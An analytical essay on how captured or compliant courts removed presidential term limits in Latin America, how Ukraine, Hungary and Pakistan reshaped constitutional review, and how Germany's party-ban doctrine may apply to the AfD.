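Honduras protected its presidential term limit more strictly than most countries have. Article 239 of its 1982 constitution barred anyone who had been president from holding the office again, and Article 374 made that rule unamendable. Officials who broke the rule, or even proposed changing it, immediately lost their posts and could not hold another for ten years, and Article 42 took citizenship away from people who promoted re-election (Landau and Sheppard 2015, *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*).

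In 2009 soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of Honduras after he tried to organise a vote on calling a constituent assembly, which his opponents saw as a plan to stay in power. As Landau and Sheppard point out, the presidential term limit later became an obstacle for the political forces that had removed him. In December 2012 Congress illegally replaced four of the five judges of the Constitutional Chamber. Juan Orlando Hernández, the president of Congress at the time, became president of the country in 2014. Rafael Callejas, a former president from Hernández's National Party, and a group of deputies, most of them from the same party, challenged the term limit.

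The Chamber ruled on 22 April 2015. Its argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The penalties for promoting re-election violated freedom of expression, which the constitution and international human rights law both protect.
2. All provisions of the constitution have the same rank, so where they conflict the Court may disapply one to keep the whole coherent.
3. Article 239 therefore does not apply.
4. Article 374 no longer has a term limit to protect, so that part of it lapses too.

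The first step has some force, since punishing people for proposing a constitutional change is a strange way to protect democracy. The third goes much too far. The Chamber could have struck down the penalties and kept the one-term limit, leaving Hondurans free to argue about it. Instead, it removed the limit entirely. One judge reportedly tried to withdraw his vote the next day and write a dissent, which alone would have sent the case to the full Supreme Court, but his colleagues refused to let him.

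The Honduran judges had also gone further than Nicaragua's. Article 239 had been in the constitution from the start, apart from technical changes, so the Chamber had set aside part of the original text rather than an amendment, along with the clause that made it unamendable. Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019), in *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution?*, ask whether any theory could justify this. They trace the idea to Germany, where the Federal Constitutional Court in 1951 approved a statement that some principles are so elementary that they bind even the makers of a constitution. The German court has never annulled a constitutional provision on that ground.

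The delegation argument can't support the Honduran ruling, because Article 239 came from the assembly that wrote the constitution, and the Supreme Court has only the powers that constitution gives it. The judges would have needed a law above the constitution. Such a law might conceivably override a clause that permitted the persecution of a minority, but a one-term limit is nothing like that. Landau and Sheppard add that the ban on re-election was itself the core of the 1982 constitution, so it could hardly conflict with that core.

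Because the old term limit was unamendable, people had no lawful way to change it, a problem the country's truth commission had warned about after Zelaya's removal. But the Chamber gave voters no chance to choose a different limit, and they might have preferred a maximum of two terms or a ban on consecutive terms.

Hernández ran in 2017 and won by less than two percentage points, in an election so irregular that the head of the Organization of American States called for a new one. He left office in January 2022. A court in New York convicted him of drug trafficking in 2024, and President Trump pardoned him in December 2025. Hernández's successor, Xiomara Castro, who is Zelaya's wife, did not run for re-election in 2025, although the ruling would have allowed it. Nasry Asfura of the National Party took office in January 2026.

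### Bolivia

Bolivians elect the judges of their constitutional court from lists that the legislature draws up. President Evo Morales's party, the Movement Toward Socialism, dominated the legislature, and the opposition called for boycotts of the judicial elections because it considered them unfair. Landau and Dixon note that four of the seven judges chosen in 2011 had held posts in Morales's administration. The legislature also suspended and later impeached three judges who had ruled against the government, on charges widely thought to be invented.

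Article 168 of the 2009 constitution, adopted while Morales was president, allowed a president one consecutive re-election. He had taken office in 2006, but the court held that his term under the old constitution did not count, so he could run in 2014. In 2015 the court allowed his supporters to seek another term for him by ordinary amendment, which required a referendum. Voters rejected the amendment in February 2016 by about 51 per cent to 49.

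In September 2017 legislators from his party asked the court to set the limit aside. It agreed on 28 November, in these steps:

1. Under the constitution, a human rights treaty takes priority over the constitution's own text where the treaty is more favourable to the individual.
2. Article 23 of the American Convention on Human Rights protects the right to vote and to be elected. It says that the law may regulate these rights only on certain grounds, including age, nationality, residence, education and criminal conviction.
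3. Time already spent in office is not one of those grounds.
4. The Convention therefore prevails over Article 168, and officials may stand for re-election without limit.

The word "only" gives this argument more textual support than the Nicaraguan or Honduran judges had. But in a 2008 case about independent candidates in Mexico, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, had already declined to treat the list as complete. If the Bolivian judges were right, Mexico's limit of a single presidential term would also be illegal. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, studied the question in 2018. Landau and Dixon report that it found no support in international law for a right to unlimited re-election and thought the dangers of indefinite rule would usually justify a limit.

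Another objection is to the courts' use of conventionality control, the duty of national judges in the region to check domestic law against the Convention. Cerqueira (2020), in *Is there a Human Right to Indefinitely Run for Reelection?*, argues that judges should not use it to change constitutional provisions that only constitution-making or amendment should change. In Bolivia, voters had just rejected an amendment to the term limits.

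Morales ran in October 2019. The official count put him just over ten points ahead, enough to avoid a run-off, but observers alleged manipulation and large protests followed. He resigned in November after the head of the army urged him to, and his supporters called it a coup. Later studies disagreed about whether the early returns had been suspicious.

### El Salvador

El Salvador's judges did not annul any part of the 1983 constitution, which disqualified anyone who had been president for more than six months in "the immediately preceding period". Another article barred presidents from staying even a day beyond the five-year term, and Article 248 made alternation in the presidency unamendable. In 2014 the Constitutional Chamber held that a president must wait ten years before returning to office.

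On 1 May 2021, the day a new legislature took office, President Nayib Bukele's party used its two-thirds majority to dismiss and replace all five judges of the Chamber. Four months later, the new judges ruled on re-election in a case that was formally about a citizen's request to take away a woman's political rights because she had promoted Bukele's re-election.

The judges reasoned that people become candidates during the current term, so the "preceding" period is the one before it. Bukele had not been president then, so he could be a candidate, but he would have to step aside six months before the new term began. The judges added that voters should not be bound by the wishes of an earlier generation.

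This reading of the disqualification clause is barely possible, and it makes little sense beside the article that required a president to leave office after five years. Courts elsewhere have used similar methods. In Senegal in 2012, five judges whom President Abdoulaye Wade had appointed held that a new term limit did not apply to him, though voters then defeated him. Burundi's Constitutional Court decided in 2015 that the president's first term did not count toward the limit because parliament had elected him. The court's vice-president refused to sign the decision, fled to Rwanda and said that judges had received death threats.

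Bukele took leave in December 2023 and won about 85 per cent of the vote two months later. In January 2025 the legislature repealed the rule that a newly elected legislature must confirm any amendment. That July it voted 57 to 3 to abolish the term limit, lengthen the term to six years and bring the next presidential election forward to 2027. Article 248 should have stopped the change to the term limit, but his party had installed the judges responsible for enforcing it.

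### The Inter-American Court's answer

Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for an opinion on 21 October 2019, the day after Morales's disputed election. The Court answered in *Advisory Opinion OC-28/21* (2021), which it adopted in June and published on 13 August. It defined indefinite re-election as a president staying in office for more than two consecutive terms.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2021) explained in a press release that indefinite re-election is not a separate human right, because neither the Convention nor any other treaty recognises it as one and it has no basis in regional custom or general principles of law. The Court also held that a ban on indefinite re-election is compatible with the Convention, in a passage quoted in MercoPress' *IACH rules presidential reelection not a human right* (2021). A term limit restricts one person's candidacy,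 but it protects political competition, and the president's party can still nominate somebody else.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights then went further than answering the Bolivian judges required. Its *Unlimited Presidential Reelection Violates the Convention and the American Declaration* (2021) finds that a country with a presidential system breaches its obligations if it lets a president run for reelection without limit. Two of the seven judges dissented, and one of them, Eugenio Zaffaroni, connected the case to Morales's removal from office.

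An advisory opinion does not by itself annul a national ruling, and presidents who controlled their courts could ignore it. El Salvador's ruling came three weeks after the Court published the opinion. The ruling allowed only a second consecutive term, so it did not meet the Court's definition of indefinite re-election, but the country's 2025 amendment does. Nicaragua left the Organization of American States in 2023.

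Bolivia changed course on 28 December 2023, when two judges of its constitutional court, sitting as a chamber, relied on the opinion and held that there is no human right to indefinite re-election. They also held that nobody may serve more than two presidential terms, consecutive or not. The ruling kept Morales out of the 2025 election. Rodrigo Paz, a centrist senator, won it and took office that November.

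The first part of the 2023 ruling is well founded. The second is much less so, because Article 168 mentions only consecutive re-election, not a return after a gap. The ruling also suited President Luis Arce, Morales's former finance minister and by then his rival for control of the party. The judges were about to stay on past the end of their own terms, which the constitutional court had extended that same month because the judicial elections were late.

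### Costa Rica and Tushnet's objection

Costa Rica's Constitutional Chamber had used much the same argument six years before Nicaragua's did. The constitution of 1949 let former presidents return after eight years out of office, but an amendment of 1969 barred them for life. Óscar Arias, who had been president from 1986 to 1990, wanted to run again. The Chamber rejected a challenge to the ban in 2000, but in April 2003, after some of its members had been replaced, it struck the ban down. It held that the legislature could not use its amending power to take away a political right, and cited Article 23 of the Convention.

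Landau and Dixon find this reasoning as weak as the later courts', but they don't call the ruling abusive. The older limit came back into force, so presidents still couldn't serve two terms in a row, and nobody was attacking the country's other institutions. Arias won narrowly in 2006 and left in 2010. In 2026 President Rodrigo Chaves had to leave office too, after voters elected Laura Fernández, the candidate he supported.

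In *Review of Dixon and Landau's Abusive Constitutional Borrowing*, the American constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet agrees with Dixon and Landau that abuse should be defined by intention, since almost any constitutional change can be an honest reform in some circumstances. But he argues that one then cannot tell whether a change is abusive from the change itself. Costa Rica's ruling, for example, escapes the charge because of what else was happening in the country. Tushnet concludes that critics must look at the government's other policies, and he suspects that they often find bad intentions where they dislike those policies. He also warns that foreign scholars depend on local experts, many of whom oppose the government they are describing.

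Tushnet offers a case for lifting term limits. Voters may elect a president to carry out what he calls an "ambitious reform agenda", and opponents may delay it until the president has to leave office. A successor from the same party could continue the work but might abandon it. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa's former vice-president, Lenín Moreno, succeeded him and abandoned his programme. Tushnet still thinks two terms is the right limit. He also accepts that Ortega is an authoritarian, but he bases that judgement on other things Ortega has done.

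Dixon and Landau (2021) reply in *Abusive Constitutional Borrowing* that their standard is relatively objective, because it uses a thin definition of democracy drawn from what constitutional democracies and theorists of democracy already agree on. That definition helps to identify damage to democracy, but it doesn't establish what the judges intended.

Tushnet is right that the legal reasoning is not enough, because the Costa Rican and Nicaraguan arguments are nearly interchangeable. But one can learn a good deal without judging a president's policies. Arias had been out of office for 13 years, while Ortega, Hernández, Morales and Bukele were all in power when the courts ruled for them. In Nicaragua, the opposition judges were missing from the bench. In Honduras and El Salvador, the president or his party had helped replace most or all of the judges. Tushnet could reply that a new government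 may have honest reasons to change a court, for example if its defeated opponents still control the court. That might explain the new judges, but it less easily explains why they let the president stay so soon afterward.

Bolivia is less clear, since the court followed its normal procedure and its judges had been elected, however unfairly. The referendum is the best evidence there. Tushnet imagines a president who asks the people to approve ending the term limit, and Morales did ask them. After they refused, his party asked the judges for the same thing, so it could no longer claim that it was only letting the people choose.

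The same checks count against Bolivia's 2023 ruling. The judges were about to overstay their terms, and they went beyond the constitution's text and excluded the sitting president's main rival. Landau and Dixon would also ask whether the ruling made elections less fair. Restoring a limit of two consecutive terms did not make them less fair, but barring a former president who had already spent four years out of office is harder to defend.

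## Ukraine's 2010 ruling and other ways to take over or disable review

The Latin American judges had to explain why a term limit was itself unlawful, and their explanations were easy to attack. A court can avoid that problem by annulling an amendment because of how parliament passed it, a ground that Garlicki and Roznai find easier to justify. But in 2010 Ukraine's Constitutional Court used a procedural ruling to give President Viktor Yanukovych powers he might not have been able to get from parliament.

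### The bargain of 2004

Ukraine's 1996 constitution made the president the dominant figure in the state. The European Court of Human Rights' *Ovcharenko and Kolos v. Ukraine* (2023) reprints the constitution's rules on amendment. Article 157 forbade amendments that would restrict human rights or threaten the country's independence or territory. Under Article 159, parliament could consider a draft amendment only with an opinion from the Constitutional Court on whether it respected such limits. Most amendments then needed the votes of a majority of all deputies in one session and two thirds (300 of 450) in the next.

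Towards the end of President Leonid Kuchma's second term, politicians drafted an amendment to weaken the presidency. According to Olszański (2010), in *Ukraine’s Constitutional Court reinstates presidential system*, the amendment passed its first vote and the Court approved it, but Kuchma's supporters lacked the two-thirds majority they needed for the second vote.

The presidential election of November 2004 broke the deadlock. Officials rigged the second round for Yanukovych, and crowds filled the centre of Kyiv in what became known as the Orange Revolution. His opponent, Viktor Yushchenko, needed a change in the election law to rerun the round. Kuchma's camp expected Yushchenko to win and wanted him to have less power. On 8 December parliament passed the election law and the constitutional amendment in a single vote, with only Yulia Tymoshenko's bloc opposed. Yushchenko won the repeat election,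 and the amendment took effect in 2006.

People questioned the amendment's legality from the start. In October 2005 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe regretted that Ukraine's parliament had not consulted the Constitutional Court as Article 159 required, and urged the authorities to deal with this quickly.

In August 2006 parliament tried to end the argument by passing a statute that barred the Court from reviewing constitutional amendments. Deputies close to Yushchenko challenged the 2004 amendment anyway, but in February 2008 the Court refused to review it. The Court remarked that an amending law had no further function once it was in force, and rejected the application because it lacked details such as the law's full title and registration number. Four months later the Court claimed the power to review amendments by striking down the 2006 statute, because the constitution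 let it review parliament's laws and made no exception for laws on amendments.

### From new judges to an old constitution

Yanukovych won the presidency in February 2010. That April, the Court reversed its 2008 ruling that only party groups could form a governing coalition. The new ruling let individual deputies join one, which legalised the coalition that Yanukovych's Party of Regions had built to replace Tymoshenko's government. KHPG, a Kharkiv human rights group, reports that one judge issued a separate opinion.

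In July, 252 deputies asked the Court to review the 2004 amendment. Four of its eighteen judges then resigned. One of them, Yaroslava Machuzhak, told the Kyiv Post in *Stacked Justice* that she left when it became obvious that the Congress of Judges, which fills a third of the seats, was going to replace her. She said all four had opposed the coalition ruling. Olszański counts three resignations and says the reasons are unclear, though he suspects pressure.

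The Congress chose new judges on 16 September, three of them from eastern regions where Yanukovych had most of his support. They took their oaths on 21 September, and the hearing began two days later. On 30 September the Court annulled the amendment in Decision 20-rp/2010.

Rechytsky (2010), in *Commentary on the Constitutional Court Judgment of 30 September 2010*, explains that the judges found two faults in the procedure used to pass the amendment. Parliament had changed the text after the Court gave its opinion without sending it back for a new one, and it had voted on the amendment together with an ordinary law, although the constitution prescribes different procedures for the two. The decision did not criticise the amendment's content. The Court held that the 1996 text applied again from the date of the judgment and ordered state bodies to bring the laws into line with it.

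Olszański's comparison of the two versions shows how much power changed hands:

| Matter | Under the 2004 amendment | Under the restored 1996 text |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Parliament's majority chose the candidate | The president chose the candidate, whom parliament had to approve, and could dismiss the prime minister alone |
| Other ministers | Parliament appointed them | The president appointed them on the prime minister's proposal |
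| Head of the security service | Parliament appointed the president's candidate | The president made the appointment |
| Government decisions | The president could suspend them and ask the Court to rule | The president could cancel them |
| Ministries | The government created and abolished them | The president created and abolished them |

Yanukovych said that everyone had to obey the Court, according to Kyiv Post's *Return to 1996 Constitution strengthens president, raises legal questions* (2010). Parliament rewrote the main laws on 7 and 8 October with hardly any debate. In *The Parliament of Ukraine adapts laws to the altered constitution* (2010), the Centre for Eastern Studies infers from this speed that the changes had been prepared in advance.

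The governing parties disliked one rule in the old text. It gave parliament a term of four years instead of five, which would have meant an election in March 2011. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Ukraine Returns to 1996 Constitution, Strengthening President Yanukovych*, they agreed within days to amend the constitution and keep the election in October 2012. Parliament passed the amendment the following February, so the deputies kept the five-year term from 2004 even though the president had regained the powers of the 1996 constitution.

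### Whether the defect was real

Parliament did break the amendment rules in 2004. Olszański writes that the violation was clear, although he has no doubt that the Court ruled in Yanukovych's interest. Bohdan Futey, an American judge who advised Ukraine on its constitution, told Yushchenko in 2005 that the procedure was flawed.

It is harder to say how serious the defect was. Rechytsky describes the changes made after the Court's opinion as stylistic. The opinion was meant to test a draft against limits such as those in Article 157, which stylistic changes were unlikely to breach. But he argues that no two legal terms mean exactly the same thing, so parliament should not be allowed to swap even synonyms without a check.

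The combined vote seems worse to me, because deputies who wanted a fair election had to accept a new form of government to get it. Rechytsky asks what would happen if parliament combined a constitutional change with a fivefold pay rise for its members. But the package was also the compromise that ended the crisis. When the Court annulled the limits on the president in 2010, Yushchenko's side had already received its half of the deal, the repeat election.

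In its *Opinion on the Constitutional Situation in Ukraine* (December 2010), the Venice Commission declined to say whether the judges had been right about Ukrainian law, but it made several criticisms. It noted that courts rarely review amendments already in force, a point reprinted with other parts of the opinion in the blog post *Constitutional review* (2011). The Commission thought that a court must explain any change in its case law well and consider how much time has passed since the amendment. If the fault is only procedural, the court should also weigh the harm that annulment would do.

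By the time of the ruling, the amendments were almost six years old, and Ukrainians had elected parliaments and a president under them. The Venice Commission noted that Yanukovych now had "far more powers than could be foreseen by the voters when he was elected". Its secretary, Thomas Markert, said in an interview republished in KHPG's *Thomas Markert* (2010) that he knew of no similar case in Europe.

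Rechytsky answers some of this by arguing that voters choose a person for an office whose powers the constitution defines, so the president remained legitimate when those powers grew. He adds that the Court could not have acted earlier on its own initiative, and that courts sometimes reverse themselves for good reasons, as the US Supreme Court did on segregation. These arguments help to show that the Court was allowed to annul the amendment, but they don't explain why it had to transfer the powers at once. Serhiy Holovaty, a deputy from Yanukovych's own party, thought the Court had no right to annul part of the constitution, and that the rules on parliament should in any case stay in force until the next election. A court worried about voters could have postponed the effect of its ruling in a similar way.

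This ruling is a less clear case of abusive judicial review than the rulings on term limits. The 1996 constitution was democratic, and Markert thought it more consistent than the 2004 version, though he also said it gave the president too much power. The 2004 version had produced years of conflict between presidents and prime ministers. Landau and Dixon call judicial review abusive only if it attacks the core of electoral democracy, and it is debatable whether this ruling did, since Ukraine kept holding contested elections. But the ruling made those elections matter less. Ryabov (2010) observes that an opposition majority in a future parliament could no longer threaten the president's agenda.

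### Parliament's reversal and the dismissed judges

Mass protests against Yanukovych began in November 2013 and turned deadly that winter. On 21 February 2014 parliament passed a law restoring the 2004 version of the constitution with some changes, and the next day it declared that he had abandoned office. Under the 1996 text, a change of this size needed an opinion from the Constitutional Court and votes in two sessions. Parliament could answer that it was recognising a text the Court had never been entitled to remove. But the 2004 version had now come into force twice without the full amendment procedure.

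On 24 February parliament dismissed the judges it had appointed, for breach of oath. Interfax-Ukraine's *Rada dismisses Constitutional Court judges appointed from its quota* names five of them and reports that 307 of the 368 deputies registered in the chamber voted for the dismissal. Parliament asked the acting president and the Congress of Judges to remove the others, and asked prosecutors to open a criminal investigation into the 2010 decision. It mainly accused the judges of amending the constitution, which only parliament may do.

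Two of the dismissed judges, Vyacheslav Ovcharenko and Mykhailo Kolos, sued. A statute protected constitutional judges from legal liability for their votes, and in June 2014 the Higher Administrative Court relied partly on that statute to find Ovcharenko's dismissal unlawful. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in December without examining in detail how far the protection went, and Kolos also lost his case.

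In January 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Ukraine had violated both men's right to respect for private life, because the dismissals had damaged their reputations and income without a sufficiently clear legal basis. It also found that Ukraine had violated their right to a fair hearing, according to its legal summary. The Court did not decide whether the 2010 ruling had been correct. It held that authorities cannot punish a judge just for a disputable reading of the law. They need something like a flagrant breach of the law or arbitrariness, and they must examine what each judge intended. The Court accepted that the upheaval had influenced parliament, but found that nobody had shown the judges' cases were urgent and that the Ukrainian courts that later reviewed them had plenty of time. It awarded the two men no damages. In *Golovin v. Ukraine* (2023) the Court applied the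 same findings to the dismissal of Anatoliy Holovin, who had chaired the Constitutional Court in 2010.

This standard protects honest judges, but it makes captured ones difficult to remove, since they seldom leave proof of what they intended. The most suspicious facts about the 2010 ruling were the sudden resignations and the quick appointments that followed them, but parliament's resolution mostly attacked the Court's legal reasoning, which was weaker evidence. The judges parliament dismissed included Ovcharenko and Kolos, who had been on the Court since 2006. Three of the judges appointed two weeks before the ruling stayed until September 2019, when their nine-year terms were ending (Constitutional Court of Ukraine, 2019).

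### Hungary's limits on amendment review

A government that does not trust its judges can also take away their power of review. In Hungary's 2010 election, Fidesz won the two-thirds majority it needed to do this.

Fidesz began using this majority against the Constitutional Court that year. When the Court struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax on severance pay, parliament amended the constitution to restrict review of laws on taxes and the budget. It also let the governing side nominate judges alone and enlarged the Court from eleven judges to fifteen. In July 2011 the Court declined to review the content of these amendments. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* reports that some people had hoped the judges would adopt a doctrine of unconstitutional amendments, if only to delay the takeover or signal that it was happening.

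The new constitution, the Fundamental Law, took effect in January 2012. Parliament had put some rules in a separate document called the Transitional Provisions. The Court annulled many of those rules in December 2012 on formal grounds, because they were not transitional and parliament had not made them part of the Fundamental Law.

Parliament replied in March 2013 with the Fourth Amendment, which wrote much of the annulled material into the Fundamental Law, where the Court's objection no longer applied. The amendment also limited the Court's review of amendments to whether parliament had followed the correct procedure, and repealed two decades of rulings the Court had made before 2012. Those rulings kept their past effects, but judges could no longer cite them as binding.

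Limiting courts to reviewing how an amendment was passed is not undemocratic in itself, and Turkey's constitution has a similar limit. In Hungary, the limit removed one of the last obstacles to a party that could already amend the constitution alone and had chosen many of the judges. Hungary's judges could not easily respond as India's had in *Minerva Mills*, because in 2011 they had declined to establish a doctrine that would let them review an amendment's content.

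An election such as the one in April 2026 does not remove the restriction, because amending the Fundamental Law requires the votes of two thirds of all deputies. The restriction would also protect a new two-thirds majority from the judges whom Fidesz appointed, since that majority could end their terms by amendment and the Court could check only the procedure. Opponents of Fidesz would then have to choose between using a method they had condemned and leaving in place judges who might block ordinary laws.

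### Pakistan's new constitutional court

In 2015, Pakistan's Supreme Court claimed the power to review constitutional amendments despite a written ban on such review. The 27th Amendment, which parliament passed in November 2025, moved constitutional cases from the Supreme Court to a new Federal Constitutional Court. The president appointed its first chief justice, Aminuddin Khan, on the prime minister's advice. The Supreme Court's precedents do not bind the new court, so its judges can apply the ban as written without overruling the 2015 decision.

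There are respectable reasons to have a separate constitutional court. Germany has one, and Pakistan's two main civilian parties proposed one in 2006, when both opposed military rule. The timing and the first appointments are harder to defend. Challenges to the previous amendment, which had given politicians more influence over the choice of judges, were still before the Supreme Court when parliament passed the 27th Amendment. The 27th also gave the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, lifelong immunity from prosecution. Two senior Supreme Court judges, Mansoor Ali Shah and Athar Minallah, resigned in protest.

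This method leaves less to dispute than Ukraine's. The judges who made the old case law no longer hear the cases, so nobody has to write an implausible judgment or defend a sudden change of case law.

### Signs of capture

Several warning signs were visible in these countries before the decisive ruling or amendment:

- Judges had left or joined the court shortly before an important case. In Ukraine, the new judges took their oaths nine days before the ruling.
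- The court had recently reversed a precedent to the same side's benefit, as Ukraine's did on coalitions in April 2010.
- The government had reacted to an unwelcome ruling by cutting the court's powers, as in Hungary after the ruling on severance pay.
- Politicians had changed the rules so that one side could choose the judges without the other's agreement.
- Those asking for an annulment had supported the rule they now attacked. Yanukovych's party voted for the 2004 amendment when it would weaken his rival.
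- The ruler had failed to get the same result through the amendment procedure, as Morales had, or seemed likely to fail. The Kyiv Post doubted in September 2010 that Yanukovych had the 300 votes he needed.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. New governments appoint judges, and courts correct their own mistakes. Opposition parties often go to court because they lack the votes to change a rule, so the last sign is much stronger evidence when a president's own majority brings the case. The signs are also hard to use after a captured court has done damage, because a government that removes the judges responsible will itself show several of the signs.

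## Party bans in Germany, from 1952 to the AfD debate

Militant democracy is an attempt to act against an antidemocratic party while it is still seeking votes, before it has the power to replace judges and capture the courts. Germany has the best-known rules for this, and its politicians are now debating whether to use them against the Alternative for Germany (AfD), the country's most popular party in some polls.

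### The argument over militant democracy

Karl Loewenstein coined the term "militant democracy" and argued for the idea in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937). He thought fascism was less a set of ideas than a technique for winning and keeping power. Fascist movements appealed to emotions that reasoned debate did little to calm, and they used free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament to gain the power to abolish them. Democracies let this happen out of loyalty to their own rules. Loewenstein wanted them to restrict some rights temporarily, as constitutional governments do in wartime. He catalogued the statutes European states had already passed against party militias, political uniforms and subversive parties, and accepted that such measures might violate fundamental principles.

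Hans Kelsen, the main author of Austria's 1920 constitution, had rejected this reasoning five years earlier. In *Verteidigung der Demokratie* ("Defence of Democracy", 1932) he argued that a democracy that resists the will of the majority, even by force, is no longer a democracy. He wrote that democrats should stay true to their flag even when the ship is sinking, and hope that the ideal of freedom will one day revive. The Nazis removed him from his professorship in Cologne the following spring.

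Kelsen's argument is strongest when the antidemocrats have a majority. The Nazi party never won more than 44 per cent of the vote in a multiparty election, so a ban in 1930 would not have defied a majority. Kelsen could answer that every minority is entitled to try to become a majority, and that a ban removes that chance. That is true, but a party that plans to end free elections claims a right it would deny to everyone else.

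Most recent defenders of militant democracy want much less of it than Loewenstein did. Alexander Kirshner, in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), argues that even antidemocrats have a legitimate claim to take part in politics, so excluding them does some moral harm even when it is justified. He would allow exclusion only to stop a group from violating other people's political rights, and never just because of what its members believe. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller also defends limited use of militant measures, mainly against parties that deny some fellow citizens equal standing, and warns that governments can easily abuse them.

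Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman argue in *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017) that limits of this kind don't solve the basic problem, which is that somebody has to decide who counts as an enemy of democracy. In their view, voters can't settle this democratically because the question is who may take part in the decision. The choice is therefore arbitrary to some degree, and those who make it can keep naming more of their rivals as enemies.

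One reply is that without bans, a party can still decide who may take part by winning power and then excluding its opponents. Another is that independent judges applying published criteria are less arbitrary than a cabinet. The strength of the second reply depends on the procedure and on how stable the criteria are, and Germany's record on both is mixed.

### Who can ban a party, and on what grounds

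Article 21 of the Basic Law lets people found parties freely, but it declares parties unconstitutional if, by their aims or their adherents' behaviour, they seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order or to endanger the country's existence. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party, whereas an interior minister can ban an ordinary association by order.

The Court cannot start a case itself. The federal government, the Bundestag or the Bundesrat must apply, and a state government may do so only against a party confined to its own state. The Bundestag can decide to apply by a simple majority. The Bundesrat needs 35 of its 69 votes. Each state casts its votes as a block, so a state whose coalition partners disagree usually abstains, which has the same effect as voting no. One of the Court's two senates then hears the case, and six of its eight judges must agree to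 a ban. If they do, the Court dissolves the party, forbids successor organisations and can confiscate its assets.

A party's rivals can therefore request a ban but can't impose one. They do choose the judges who decide, though this currently requires two-thirds majorities.

The current test dates from the judgment on the National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD), a small neo-Nazi party. The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) summarises it, and it comes down to these steps:

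1. The party aims to abolish or undermine at least one element of the free democratic basic order, which the Court reduces to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Hidden aims count too.
2. The party works towards that aim actively and systematically. Merely holding the views is not enough, but the party need not have created a specific danger.
3. Specific and weighty indications make it seem at least possible that the party will succeed.

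The Court generally attributes to a party the statements made by its leaders and senior officials and in its publications. Statements by ordinary members count only if they express the party's political will, for example because they reflect a basic tendency within it. Unlike the European Court of Human Rights, the Court does not separately ask whether a ban would be proportionate.

### The bans of 1952 and 1956

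Former Nazis founded the Socialist Reich Party (SRP) in 1949, and in May 1951 it won 11 per cent of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony. The federal government asked the Court to ban the party that November. The Court did so in October 1952, finding that the SRP resembled Hitler's party in its programme, leadership and organisation. The judges also gave their first definition of the free democratic basic order, which included the separation of powers, independent courts and the right to form an opposition.

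The government had applied to ban the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) in the same month, but that case took almost five years. By the time the Court banned the KPD in August 1956, the party's share of the vote had fallen from 5.7 per cent in the 1949 federal election to 2.2 per cent in 1953, and it had lost all its seats in the Bundestag. For a ban, the Court required an actively combative, aggressive attitude towards the existing order, but held that it could ban a party with no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future.

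The SRP ban is easier to defend than the KPD ban, since the SRP was growing and its leaders had recently served a dictatorship. The KPD was already losing voters when it was banned, and prosecutors then pursued thousands of suspected communists for continuing its work. In 1968 communists founded a new party with a similar name, and the government did not try to ban it.

### Two attempts to ban the NPD

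In 2001 the federal government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat all applied to ban the NPD. Shortly before the hearing, the judges learned that some of the people the applicants had quoted were informants for the intelligence services. Informants also sat on the party's executive bodies.

This caused two problems. A party can't plan its defence freely if some of its leaders report to the other side. And if people paid by the state helped to express the party's aims, a court can't be sure whose aims it is judging. In March 2003, three of the seven judges then hearing the case held that these defects were too serious for it to continue. The other four disagreed, but continuing required six votes, so the case ended without a decision on the NPD's aims.

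The Bundesrat applied again to have the NPD banned, alone, in December 2013. It convinced the judges that the police and intelligence services had deactivated all their informants in the NPD's leadership by the time the Bundesrat announced its plan to apply, and that nobody had spied on the party's legal strategy. The same condition would apply to a case against the AfD, so the agencies would have to give up their sources in its leadership before they knew whether the Court would ban the party.

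In January 2017 the judges unanimously found that the NPD met the first two steps of the test. The party wanted an ethnically defined "people's community" that would have deprived minorities of most of their rights, which violates human dignity, and it was working systematically to replace parliamentary democracy. The judges also found that the party resembled National Socialism in nature, but said such a resemblance can only be evidence and does not replace any part of the test.

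The application failed because the NPD had no prospect of achieving its aims. It had fewer than 6,000 members and one seat in the European Parliament, had never gained a lasting place in any state parliament, and could find no coalition partners. The judges also considered whether it could get its way by intimidation, but found that it had achieved the local dominance it wanted in only one place, the tiny village of Jamel. They expressly abandoned the KPD standard, under which a party could be banned even if it had no prospect of success.

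The new standard is better, because taking an option away from voters needs a stronger reason than distaste for a party that can't win. But the change also partly supports Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman. The relevant words of Article 21 were the same in 1956 and 2017, yet judges reached opposite conclusions about whether a party with no chance of success could be banned.

Parliament responded in 2017 by amending Article 21 so that the Court can exclude a party from public funding. The party must be oriented towards abolishing or undermining the free democratic basic order, but it needs no prospect of success. In January 2024 the Court excluded the NPD, which had renamed itself Die Heimat ("The Homeland"), from funding for six years. It also held that the amendment was compatible with the eternity clause. By then the party was winning too few votes to qualify for the main subsidy, so it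 lost little beyond tax advantages, such as those on donations.

### Applying the test to the AfD

The AfD's case is almost the reverse of the NPD's. In 2017 the judges were sure of the NPD's aims but saw no chance that it would achieve them. The AfD plainly has a chance of achieving its aims, and the dispute is over whether its most radical members speak for the whole party.

In May 2025 the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, the domestic intelligence agency, raised the AfD from a suspected case to "confirmed right-wing extremist". It said the party as a whole had an extremist character that disregarded human dignity. The AfD sued, and on 26 February 2026 an administrative court in Cologne ordered the agency to stop using the label until a final ruling. *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD* (Shelton and Hallam, 2026) reports that the judges found potentially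 unconstitutional demands within the party, including bans on minarets and the Muslim call to prayer, but too little evidence to call the whole party extremist. The agency may still monitor the party as a suspected case.

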